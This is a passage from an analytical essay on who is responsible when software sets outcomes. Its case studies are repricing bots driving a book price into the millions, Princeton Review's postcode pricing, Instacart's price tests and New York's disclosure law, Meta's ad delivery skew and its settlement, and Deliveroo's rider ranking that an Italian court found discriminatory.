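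Each rule makes sense alone, but together they push the price up. If bordeebook asks $100, profnath asks $99.83, and bordeebook then asks $126.84. Every round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Starting from $100, the price passes $1,000 in ten rounds and reaches the $23.7 million peak in about 52, which is less than eight weeks at one round a day. With profnath's rule unchanged, a smaller bordeebook margin, as long as it was above about 0.17%, would also have sent the price up without limit, only more slowly.

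The price resulted from the two sellers' rules interacting, and neither seller chose it. The programs didn't learn anything, and either seller could have worked out the result with a calculator if it had known the other's rule. Booksellers have always watched their rivals' prices, but one who did it by hand would have stopped long before the price reached a million. Under Naumov and Tao's test, both sellers are responsible, because either could have prevented the price by setting a ceiling in its software. That seems right, though they probably did little harm, since nobody is known to have paid the price.

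On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed the problem, but bordeebook's rule was still running.

### Tutoring priced by postcode

A company can set its prices deliberately and still charge one group more without anyone deciding to. The Princeton Review sells preparation for the SAT, an American college admissions test, and its website asked customers for their postcode before quoting a price for online tutoring. In 2015 the investigative newsroom ProPublica entered different postcodes and reported, in *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*, that the same course cost $6,600 in some places and $8,400 in others.

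ProPublica then tested whether prices varied with an area's income, racial make-up or level of education. A high median income and a large Asian population seemed to matter most for the highest prices, according to a passage quoted in RealClearPolicy's *Why Asians Pay More for Test Prep* (2015). ProPublica's methods paper, *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, reports that Asians were 1.8 times as likely as other people to be quoted a higher price. People in high-income postcodes were twice as likely to be quoted a higher price as people with lower incomes.

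The company replied that its prices depended on its costs and on local competition, as AsAmNews' *Asian Americans Charged More for SAT Prep Course* (2015) reports. It added that the expensive postcodes also had more journalists, Democratic voters and finance workers. Fortune (2015) compared Flushing, a part of New York where over 70% of residents are Asian and the median income is below the national average, with Dallas, where under 3% are Asian. Families in Flushing paid $8,400, while even the richest in Dallas paid $6,600. But the rest of New York City also paid $8,400. The contrast therefore fits the company's account, since a firm that charges more throughout New York will charge more to any group concentrated there.

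The reply is less convincing about costs, because online tutors come from the same pool wherever the customer lives. *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, a companion study, makes this point. It collected quotes for another package in 32,989 postcodes and found only three prices: $2,760 in about 74% of them, $3,000 in 18% and $3,240 in 8%. Local competition or customers' willingness to pay could still explain the difference.

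A person could easily have set three prices by area, so a shopper who wonders why something costs more here has someone to ask. But apparently nobody had decided that Asian customers should pay more on average, and the company's reply doesn't suggest that anyone had checked whether they did. This is the gap in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. Fortune, citing ProPublica, notes that American law forbids even unintentional racial discrimination in housing, which gives landlords a reason to look for such patterns themselves.

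### The same groceries at five prices

Instacart, an American delivery company, takes grocery orders for other companies' stores. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union, tested whether Instacart's customers all saw the same prices. In September 2025, volunteers chose the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time, took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. The researchers ran five of these tests, covering three Safeway stores and two Target stores. They received submissions from 437 people and used 193 after removing those with missing or wrong items.

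About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals differed by about 7% on average.

The researchers also tried to find out why some shoppers saw higher prices than others. They compared shoppers by age, race, gender and income, and in some tests by how often they had used Instacart, but found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. In one test, 14 people sat in the same conference room and still saw different prices, so their location can't have been the cause. The volunteers weren't representative of the country, and 193 people across five stores are too few to rule out a small effect. Still, the results fit Instacart's explanation that it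 assigned customers to price groups at random.

One of the study's most quoted figures is that 92% of shoppers in the Seattle test saw a basket total above the lowest one. Because this figure compares shoppers only with each other, it can't show whether nearly all of them were overcharged or whether most saw the ordinary price and a few got a test discount. Instacart says most customers do see the standard price.

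The other figure, a cost of about $1,200 a year, is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates a household of four spends on groceries annually. It is roughly how much more a household would pay in a year if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. If Instacart kept drawing customers at random, most households would get a mix of higher and lower prices. Instacart called the estimate "completely wrong", which is fair as a criticism of the typical cost, but its reply didn't offer another figure.

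### Who was running the tests

In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, whose software runs pricing experiments. It advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%, and told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

After the study came out, Instacart replied in *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*, describing itself as "a retail enablement company" that does not control base prices. It said that retailers set those prices and that the tests helped them learn how sensitive customers in general were to an item's price. Instacart had told the researchers that only ten retailers ran such tests. The journalist Faye James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the company did not name them.

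Safeway's owner, Costco and Kroger did not answer the researchers' questions about the experiments, and Sprouts declined to comment. However, Costco accidentally sent Consumer Reports an email exchange with Instacart. According to KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%*, Consumer Reports said the emails confirmed that the experiments were meant to measure price sensitivity. If so, at least one retailer knew the purpose of the tests and left Instacart to defend them.

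Target, however, told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's published prices and added an amount to cover its own costs. It was testing different amounts at the time of the study. So Instacart set up the test for Target's groceries, supplied the software and decided how much to add, all without Target's agreement.

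Instacart said that food brands using its advertising service "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts. A shopper's final price could therefore depend on the store's base price, a random test and a brand's discount based on the shopper's behavior.

*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a set of slides for a United Nations working group, compares Instacart's denials with its patents, which describe using purchase history, age, household size and income. Instacart said the patents used broad language "to preserve optionality". The study's own comparisons are better evidence of what Instacart was doing in September 2025, since a patent shows what a company might do.

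On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* that it was ending the tests "effective immediately" and that retailers could no longer use Eversight to run them there. This weakens the claim that the prices were the retailers' responsibility. Instacart could make every customer of a store see the same item price with a single decision, so by Himmelreich's test it controlled whether those prices varied, even where a retailer had set the base price and a random draw had determined which customer saw which price.

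Customers may still pay different amounts. Retailers can vary their prices between stores, and Instacart said it would keep letting retailers and brands test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Two families shopping at the same store now see the same price for a box of cereal, but one may also see a coupon.

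### One price, the old manager and the haggler

Suppose a shopper in Washington sees eggs priced at $4.79 and learns that someone else saw the same eggs at $3.99. Who the shopper should complain to depends partly on what they think should have happened instead.

They may think the store should have charged everyone the same. Instacart says its tests showed some people slightly more than the earlier price and others slightly less. If the eggs used to cost $4.59, this shopper has lost 20 cents and the other has gained 60. Here, comparing a personal price with a uniform one points to whoever decided to stop charging a single price, whereas in the milk example it pointed to nobody in particular. If Instacart's account is right, Safeway made that decision for its eggs and Instacart made it possible. For Target's groceries, Instacart made the decision alone.

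The shopper may instead think of the manager who used to set the price. Instacart points out that retailers have long tested prices in their physical stores. A manager who tested a price of $4.79 in one branch and $3.99 in another would have been the person to ask about the difference. This comparison works fairly well for Safeway but not for Target, whose managers set the shelf price and had no say in what Instacart added. For Target, the better predecessor is whoever at Instacart set the markup before the company began varying it, if there was such a person.

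Shopkeepers also charged customers different prices when they haggled, a practice that price tags replaced more than a century ago, as Groundwork Collaborative notes. A shopkeeper might have asked one customer for more because of an expensive coat. The customer could have offered less, and would have known that other people paid different prices. Instacart's customers could not bargain and did not know that prices varied between shoppers.

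The comparison with a haggler is odd in one respect, because the tests assigned prices at random. A shopkeeper who rolled a die before naming each price would have no reason for charging a particular customer more, and could only say that they wanted to find out what people would pay. That explanation is complete, and less embarrassing than the one the milk shop might have to give if its software charged more to people without cars. Whoever wanted to find out has to give the explanation, which again means the retailer in Safeway's case and Instacart in Target's. The comparison also draws attention to the secrecy. Instacart has to answer for that in both cases, because it ran the page where people saw the prices and had told retailers that customers wouldn't know.

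The secrecy may matter more than the 20 cents. In a survey that James describes, 72% of people who had used Instacart in the previous year did not want it to charge customers different prices for any reason. That includes random tests, which are probably the fairest way to vary prices.

### A notice that names an algorithm

New York already had a law about such prices, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which the governor signed in May 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this notice with it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

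The law defines an algorithm very broadly. Hintze Law's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Takes Effect* (2025) quotes the definition as an automated process "that uses a set of rules to define a sequence of operations". That would cover even the two multiplications behind the fly book, but those sellers would not have needed the notice because they used no personal data. The Princeton Review probably would have needed it. Goodwin's *New York Enacts Legislation Requiring the Disclosure of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) gives the example of a hotel that charges people more because they book from a rich postcode. If Instacart's tests were as random as the company says, they fall outside the law, even though Instacart's customers had the least chance of guessing what was going on.

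The state's attorney general can seek penalties of $1,000 per violation, and customers cannot sue under the law themselves, according to BCLP's *New York's Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms*. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that any customer was harmed, or work out what the price would have been without the algorithm. A business breaks the law by leaving out the notice, even if the customer got a bargain. Insurers and some financial firms are exempt.

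The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the law before it took effect. It argued that the exemptions were arbitrary and that the law violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments, according to Retail TouchPoints' *NRF Sues to Block New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosures* (2025). The attorney general held off enforcing the law during the case. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit, reasoning that the required notice is factual and only discloses what retailers do, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*. The law took effect on 10 November 2025 (Epstein Becker Green, *When Your Data Sets Your Price*).

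The notice is accurate, but like the European form for reporting trades, it can attribute a decision to an algorithm without naming a person. Groundwork Collaborative also complains that it leaves out which data the business used and whether the data raised or lowered the price. Customers can learn from the notice that there is something to ask about, but the attorney general is better placed to get an answer because the office can demand documents and impose consequences, as Bovens requires of a forum.

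In January 2026 the attorney general wrote to Instacart that its pricing disclosures were "buried" on a page that customers could reach only through fine print. Godoy (2026) reports that the letter asked for Instacart's agreements with 14 retailers and brands, and how it had chosen the customers for its experiments. Those documents could show who had authority over each test, which shoppers would not learn from a notice beside the eggs. Instacart said it believed it was complying fully with the law.

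Federal regulators have moved more slowly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Instacart's pricing technology, but the agency would not confirm it. That month Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to settle an unrelated FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions. On 28 October 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. James reports that the companies have 45 days to answer and that the orders are for a study, so the FTC is not accusing any of them of breaking the law.

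Instacart responded to the FTC's orders by saying that retailers set the prices on its website, according to *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026). Ten months earlier, it had described Target as an exception. The orders ask each company for the inputs, tools and procedures it uses, so Instacart should have to give a more detailed answer.

New York's lawmakers have moved from disclosure towards a ban. In June 2026 the state legislature passed a bill against surveillance pricing, the use of shoppers' personal data to charge them different prices (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*). On 19 November the governor was still deciding whether to sign it, according to Clark (2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). A business group was campaigning for a veto,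 arguing that the bill would also forbid some personal discounts. The attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputed this.

New York City's council approved its own ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and an exception for genuine discounts such as loyalty schemes (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Both bans target the use of personal data, so a store that showed its customers different prices at random would apparently not break either.

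## Facebook's ad delivery: choosing who sees each advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook writes the advertisement, picks an audience, such as every adult in North Carolina, and sets a budget. Software at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, then chooses which members of that audience see the advertisement. Researchers call this second stage ad delivery. People who aren't shown an advertisement can't easily find out that others saw it.

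### An auction for every space

Whenever someone's screen has room for an advertisement, the software holds an auction among all the advertisements whose audience includes that person. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta bid for them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing advertisements:

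Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking a link. The quality score is a rating of the advertisement's text and images. Facebook shows the person the advertisement with the highest total value.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat and a shop advertises shoes. Both advertisements have the same quality score, and Meta bids $1 a click for the flat and $2 for the shoes. The software predicts that Ann has a 3% chance of clicking on the flat and Ben a 1% chance, and that each has a 1% chance of clicking on the shoes. For Ann, the flat is worth 3 cents and the shoes 2 cents, so she sees the flat. For Ben, the flat is worth only 1 cent, so he sees the shoes. The landlord never asked for Ann instead of Ben, and Meta does not tell the landlord about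 the predictions or the individual bids.

Before online advertising, nobody had the job of choosing a viewer each time an advertisement appeared. The closest job was that of the media buyer, who chose newspapers and television programmes for advertisers. A media buyer could favour a paper with mostly female readers, but the same advertisement appeared in every copy. Companies that advertised by post chose individual names, but they took them from a list in advance, which is more like an advertiser choosing its audience on Facebook.

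Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination through optimization* that anyone could read the advertisements in a newspaper aimed at somebody else, and that journalists could check who was advertising where. On Facebook, a person may never learn that a lumber yard is hiring if the software predicts that they won't be interested in the job.

### Eleven jobs, one audience

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to find out whether delivery alone could skew who saw them. In each test, they ran advertisements at the same time with the same target audience and budget, then compared who saw each one.

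Facebook reported how many men and women saw each advertisement, but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from one group of cities, including Raleigh, and 400,000 Black voters from another group, including Charlotte. Facebook reported where people saw each advertisement, so the researchers could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. They also uploaded a second list with the cities reversed, in case people in Charlotte had different interests from people in Raleigh. About 10% of the advertisements went to people outside these areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

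They then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five photographs for each. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. All the advertisements competed with the same advertisers for the same people, so competition alone could not explain these differences. The figures for sex are more reliable than those for race. The job test used a single large list without reversing the cities, so some of the racial difference could be a difference between Raleigh and Charlotte.

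The housing test did use both lists. The researchers estimated that white people made up 27% of the viewers of advertisements for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses to buy. An advertisement that only linked to Google had about the same share of white viewers as the luxury rentals. The evidence of skew is therefore the difference between the audiences for the two kinds of housing. A mostly Black audience is not enough by itself, since Black and white people may have used Facebook at different rates.

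### Pictures that only the software could see

Ali and colleagues tested whether the software was just responding to who clicked first. They took five photographs that they expected to interest mostly men and five that they expected to interest mostly women, and made them 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. When the ads targeted all American users, the people who saw the faint "male" pictures were nearly 60% male, and those who saw the faint "female" ones were about 45% male. The visible versions produced similar results.

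Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the software must have classified the images automatically and used the result to choose viewers. In another test, the researchers ran a bodybuilding advertisement and a cosmetics advertisement for six hours, then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women among viewers had reversed, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

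The advertiser still has some influence, because it chooses the picture and the budget. When the same advertisement was aimed at the same audience, men made up more than 55% of the people it reached on a budget of $1 a day, and less than 45% on $50 a day. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an advertiser with little money loses those auctions. The difference results from many companies' bids combined with Facebook's auction rules, without anyone deciding that small advertisers should mostly reach men.

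Meta has the larger share of responsibility for the skew. It designed the auction, makes the predictions and can measure the results, so it can control the pattern of delivery even though nobody there chose to show Ann the flat. An employer can pick a different photograph but can't tell how the software will interpret it. Facebook required housing advertisers to certify that they complied with anti-discrimination law, although these advertisers had no report of their viewers' race.

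These tests covered only the researchers' own advertisements, so they can't show how advertisements for lumber jobs reach people in general. Later audits found similar effects elsewhere. Imana and colleagues describe studies, some their own, in which job and education advertisements reached skewed audiences in ways that may break anti-discrimination law.

### From a charge to a settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination on 28 March 2019, over the targeting options it gave advertisers and the way it delivered their ads. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that delivery played a part. Ali and colleagues published the first version of their results six days after the charge. In another case, Facebook had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The test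 with the transparent pictures makes that hard to accept, because the ads reached different audiences even though the advertiser's instructions were identical.

The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued and settled on the same day in June 2022. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta also had to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and to train several groups of staff in housing law, including engineers who worked on ranking. The agreement did not name anyone as responsible for ad delivery.

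Its most important term required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System, or VRS, which narrows the gap between the people who could see a housing ad and the people who do. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias is "a question of will" and had never been one of feasibility.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

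The system first works out what share of an advertisement's views each group would get if delivery were neutral. To do this, it takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and weights each person by how many advertisements they saw. It then compares these shares with each group's share of the actual views. Meta takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes.

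The variance is half the sum of the differences between the neutral and actual shares. Suppose the neutral shares for an advertisement for a flat are 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the actual shares are 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The differences are 10, 10, 0 and 0 percentage points, so the variance is 10%. To match the neutral shares, a tenth of the views would have to go to white people instead of Black people.

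While the advertisement runs, the software repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the bid for particular viewers. If too few men are seeing the landlord's advertisement, it might raise the bid for Ben from $1 to $2.50 a click. Showing him that advertisement is then worth 2.5 cents, more than showing him the one for shoes. The part of the software that adjusts bids does not receive Ben's sex or race, but uses a numerical summary of him and the latest variance to predict which change will reduce the variance.

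Meta and the government agreed how many housing advertisements had to come within a certain variance in each four-month period. Imana and colleagues list the targets:

| Variance | Advertisements with at least 300 views | Advertisements with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
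| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

These targets apply to the overall pattern of delivery. If Ben isn't shown the flat, Meta has not broken the agreement and does not have to tell him why. Even an advertisement with a large racial gap doesn't break the agreement if enough other advertisements are within the limit. Like the market access rule in the Knight Capital case, the agreement holds the company responsible for how its system behaves, so it doesn't matter that no person used to choose who saw each advertisement.

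The settlement also avoids comparing the software with a media buyer. Its baseline is a hypothetical delivery in which each group gets the same share of this advertisement's views as it gets of all advertisement views. This baseline is reasonable, but it isn't the only one possible. It gives someone who sees 1,000 advertisements a month ten times as much weight as someone who sees 100, so it assigns more of the views to a group that uses Facebook heavily.

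### What the targets missed

Counting views instead of people leaves a loophole. Imana and colleagues imagine an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women each account for half the views, so the variance is zero for an audience whose neutral shares are equal.

The targets also count every advertisement equally, whether it has a thousand views or a million. Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political advertisements from 2024 to estimate how much this could matter. Leaving out a random 19% would exempt about 19% of the views, but leaving out the most-viewed 19% would exempt about 79%. They say the terms allowed this, but do not claim that Meta did it.

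They also tested the system by running pairs of advertisements for things like golf, hair products and college courses. They labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched VRS on. In all 18 tests for race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In most of the tests for sex, the variance was already small without VRS.

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that had VRS on. This weakens their results, because any set of results tends to be close to its own average. Still, advertisements for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women would probably not have drawn such similar audiences unless the system was working.

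VRS narrowed the gap, but on average advertisements with it reached 9.8% fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six tests of the hair product, both of the groups compared saw less of it. If fewer women see the landlord's flat and no more men do, the gap narrows without making anyone better off. In most tests, the researchers got better results with a simple alternative, splitting the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each.

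Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend VRS to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues tested the hair product advertisement under different labels. Black people made up 60% to 65% of its viewers with no label, 55% to 60% with a job or credit label, and 43% to 44% with the housing label. The test used only one advertisement, shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the system more strictly where it had promised a court specific results.

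### Who checked, and until when

An outside reviewer had to verify that Meta met the targets. The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent. If Meta missed the targets, it had to explain why and how it would fix the problem, and after two failures in a row the dispute could go to court. This comes close to Bovens's idea of accountability, since somebody could question Meta and Meta could face consequences.

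Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, working from summary figures that Meta supplied. It could recalculate the variance, but it ran no test advertisements and received no cost data, so it could not have discovered that VRS made housing advertisements more expensive.

Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. The government's promise not to sue over the same kind of conduct was due to end the same day. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced whether VRS kept running after that date. Meta could have kept it voluntarily, as it did for jobs and credit. But unless the parties extended the agreement, no court order now requires Meta to use VRS, and no reviewer has to check the results.

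Meta has changed how it delivers advertisements since the audits. Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, reports that Meta now uses one model to predict responses to advertisements everywhere they appear on its apps, and that click-through rates rose by 12%. A model that predicts clicks better might rely less on crude stereotypes, or it might learn subtler ones. The percentages from 2019 and 2025 don't show which, because they measure earlier software.

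### Steering students to colleges

The settlement did not cover education. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in the local court of Washington, D.C., in February 2025. Its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta's software disproportionately shows for-profit colleges' advertisements to Black users and public colleges' advertisements to white users. Brookings, a think tank, describes the lawsuit as one of the few that concern only delivery, not advertisers' targeting.

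In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused Meta's request to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether Meta discriminates. But her answers to Meta's defences show what the law may require when nobody chose the individual viewers.

Meta argued that the Equal Rights Center had not adequately alleged either intentional discrimination or an unjustified effect on one group. Judge Williams held that it was enough for the Center to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. The practice was Meta's use of its delivery software, and the disparity was that Black users were more likely to see certain advertisements. Under this approach, the Center does not have to find an employee who wanted Black students to see advertisements from for-profit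 colleges.

Meta also relied on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability as publishers of what other people post. It argued that the suit treated it as the publisher of advertisements the colleges had written. Judge Williams replied that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering, not from the advertisements' content. It made no difference that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' advertisements.

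Meta's argument has some force, since deciding what to show to whom is a large part of publishing. Neither the US Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had ruled on the point, so a higher court could disagree. But Section 230 protects a website from liability for other people's material, and the colleges did not choose which students would see their ads. If Meta isn't accountable for that choice, it is hard to see who would be.

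In *Liapes v. Facebook*, a California appeal court allowed a woman to sue over advertisements that Facebook allegedly withheld from her because of characteristics such as her age. Techdirt's *An Appeals Court Broke Media Advertising* (2023) called the decision "really terrible". Newspapers have always sold advertisers access to particular kinds of readers, and a rule against every difference in audience would make most advertising impossible. Ali and colleagues did not object to all skew. They thought it might not matter legally if cosmetics advertisements went mostly to women, but that skew could matter for jobs and housing, where American law already restricts how companies advertise.

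The Equal Rights Center also claims that Meta misled users by telling them it matched advertisements to people by relevance, without saying that race played a part. The District's consumer law does not require proof that Meta meant to mislead anyone. Meta could reply that its software predicts clicks and that race is merely correlated with the results. That reply would be weaker against the Center's first claim, which concerns the disparity itself. To win on the second claim, the Center will probably have to show how much race, or a proxy for it, affects the predictions, and Meta holds most of that evidence.

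## Deliveroo in Bologna: a continuous ranking of riders

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's food delivery riders in Italy competed for shifts through a ranking that no manager drew up. Three local unions in Bologna sued the company's Italian subsidiary, and on 31 December 2020 the city's court (Tribunale di Bologna) ruled the system discriminatory. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), an article in an Italian labour-law journal, calls this the first Italian court decision on algorithmic discrimination, and probably the first in Europe.

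### Three times on a Monday

Each Monday, riders could book sessions for the following week, but some could start booking earlier than others. Deliveroo gave every rider two scores, based on the last 14 days for which they had booked work. The reliability score fell if a rider booked a session but did not log in within its first 15 minutes. The participation score depended on how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, the busiest hours for takeaway food.

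Together, the scores determined when a rider could open the booking calendar. Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups and estimated how many hours he could book in each.

| Calendar opens | Who can book | Hours Prisco could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | The 15% of riders with the best scores | Up to 40 |
| 3 p.m. | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 5 p.m. | Everyone else | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

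The later groups could book only the sessions that earlier groups had left. Because each group was a fixed share of the riders, most riders would have been in the last one even if everybody had turned up for every session. A small change in score could also greatly affect how much work a rider got. Prisco said that his reliability fell from 86% to 81% after he cancelled some weekend sessions at short notice, which moved him from the second group to the third. He estimated that he lost at least 11 hours of work a week as a result.

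The ranking was continuous in that new working days kept replacing old ones in each rider's record, though the scores affected bookings only once a week. Deliveroo never told the court exactly how it calculated the scores.

### What a shift manager used to do

Shift managers at courier firms used to do parts of this job. They drew up the rota, remembered who had failed to turn up, and saved the busy Saturday evenings for couriers they could rely on. If a courier missed a Friday, the manager could call and ask why, and a decent manager would not hold the absence against someone whose child was in hospital.

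But no manager compared every rider with every other by the same formula and let only the top 15% choose first. A manager could have decided that eighteen of twenty couriers had done well, which a system of fixed shares doesn't allow. The manager also had to decide whom to leave out on Saturday. At Deliveroo, nobody refused Prisco a shift, but when he opened the calendar at 5 p.m., other riders had taken them all.

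Workers do not always benefit when a manager can ask why they were absent. A manager who learned that a courier had been on strike might give them the worst shifts for a month. A formula that does not take reasons into account at least prevents that kind of spite, as well as favouritism. The unions alleged that Deliveroo had introduced the ranking just as its riders began to strike, in 2017 and 2018, but the court's ruling does not depend on this.

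### Why treating everyone alike was discrimination

Italian law forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whatever the employer's intentions. The protection covers trade-union activity. A rider who joined a strike would not log in, which would lower their reliability score and perhaps their participation score too, if the strike fell on a weekend evening. The judge, Chiara Zompì, held that Deliveroo discriminated by treating a rider who skipped a session for a trivial reason the same as one who was on strike, ill, disabled or looking after a sick child.

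Deliveroo argued that riders could stay away whenever they liked, because they could log in and then refuse every order. But riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, so a rider who was on strike or at home with a fever would have had to go there first. Riders could also cancel a session beforehand, but during a strike this would have given Deliveroo time to find replacements and defeated the strike's purpose. If they cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice, the day still counted in their record and could lower their scores.

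The company also said that booking was optional, since riders could log in without a booking wherever there was a free place, but Prisco had never found one. Deliveroo's only witness, Martino Madelli, thought there would usually be some places left, but accepted that bookings could fill certain hours completely. Deliveroo defended the rule mainly by arguing that the riders were self-employed, which the judge thought too abstract to show that the rule was necessary.

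Deliveroo had stopped using the scores to control bookings on 2 November 2020, so it argued that there was nothing left to decide. Zompì disagreed, because the company still denied that it had discriminated and the unions were also claiming damages. She ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 plus costs, to publish the ruling on its website and in the "frequently asked questions" on its platform, and to pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. The unions did not have to identify any rider who had lost work, and the ruling awarded no money to individual riders. In *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, Lomas quotes Deliveroo's response that the judgment concerned a "historic optional booking model" that it no longer used anywhere.

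### Leaving something out as a choice

Deliveroo had told the court that its platform had no information about why riders missed sessions and that the company did not want any. Zompì rejected the inference that nobody had decided to penalise strikers, relying on Madelli's evidence. He had explained that Deliveroo did correct a rider's scores when an accident kept the rider from working consecutive shifts and when the site crashed. It did this with a program that simulated the rider's attendance at the missed session. The company's internal procedures listed these two exceptions and allowed no others.

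Deliveroo could therefore take reasons into account, and did so when it thought they deserved it. Zompì concluded that the company consciously chose to ignore all other reasons.

This is convincing, because somebody must have decided to allow only two exceptions. Zompì objected that riders had no way to justify an absence, even with proof of a reason that the law protects. She did not require Deliveroo to accept every excuse, so the company could not have answered her by saying that a crash is easier to verify than a sick child.

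The unions could probably have won without this argument, since indirect discrimination does not require a deliberate choice. The argument matters because it identifies a decision owner. Nobody at Deliveroo put Prisco in the third group, so nobody could have explained his position by recalling their opinion of him. But the company had decided which absences to excuse, and someone there presumably had the authority to add a third exception. As in the Dutch benefit agencies, the discretion had moved to whoever designed the system. The ruling doesn't name that person, and only the company had to pay.

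The argument also needs a limit, because every program ignores almost every fact about a situation. The court objected that Deliveroo's scores ignored strikes and illness, because Italian law already protects people who miss work for those reasons. It did not object that the scores also ignored the weather and a rider's rent. The shop that sets a personal price for milk has no similar set of legally protected reasons to go by. If its software ignored a shopper's poverty, someone would have to establish that the shop should have considered it before holding the shop responsible for the omission.

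Zompì's reasoning would be weaker if the system had learned its own criteria. Suppose Deliveroo had told a program to fill as many shifts as possible and to learn from past records which riders should book first. The program might have found that riders who miss the same Friday evening as many of their colleagues often do so again, and ranked them lower. That would single out strikers, even though nobody at the company had considered strikes. There would be no list of exceptions to show that the company had considered them, and Deliveroo could truthfully say that it had never chosen the criterion.

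The company would still have chosen the goal and the data, and it could have checked how riders fared after a strike. But the complaint would then be that it failed to check, rather than that it made a conscious choice. The unions might still win, because in Italian discrimination cases the employer must justify itself once there is enough evidence of a disadvantage. That evidence would be harder to collect than in Bologna, where the unions could work out what would happen to a striker from rules Deliveroo had published on its website.

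### Looking for the human reviewer at Foodinho

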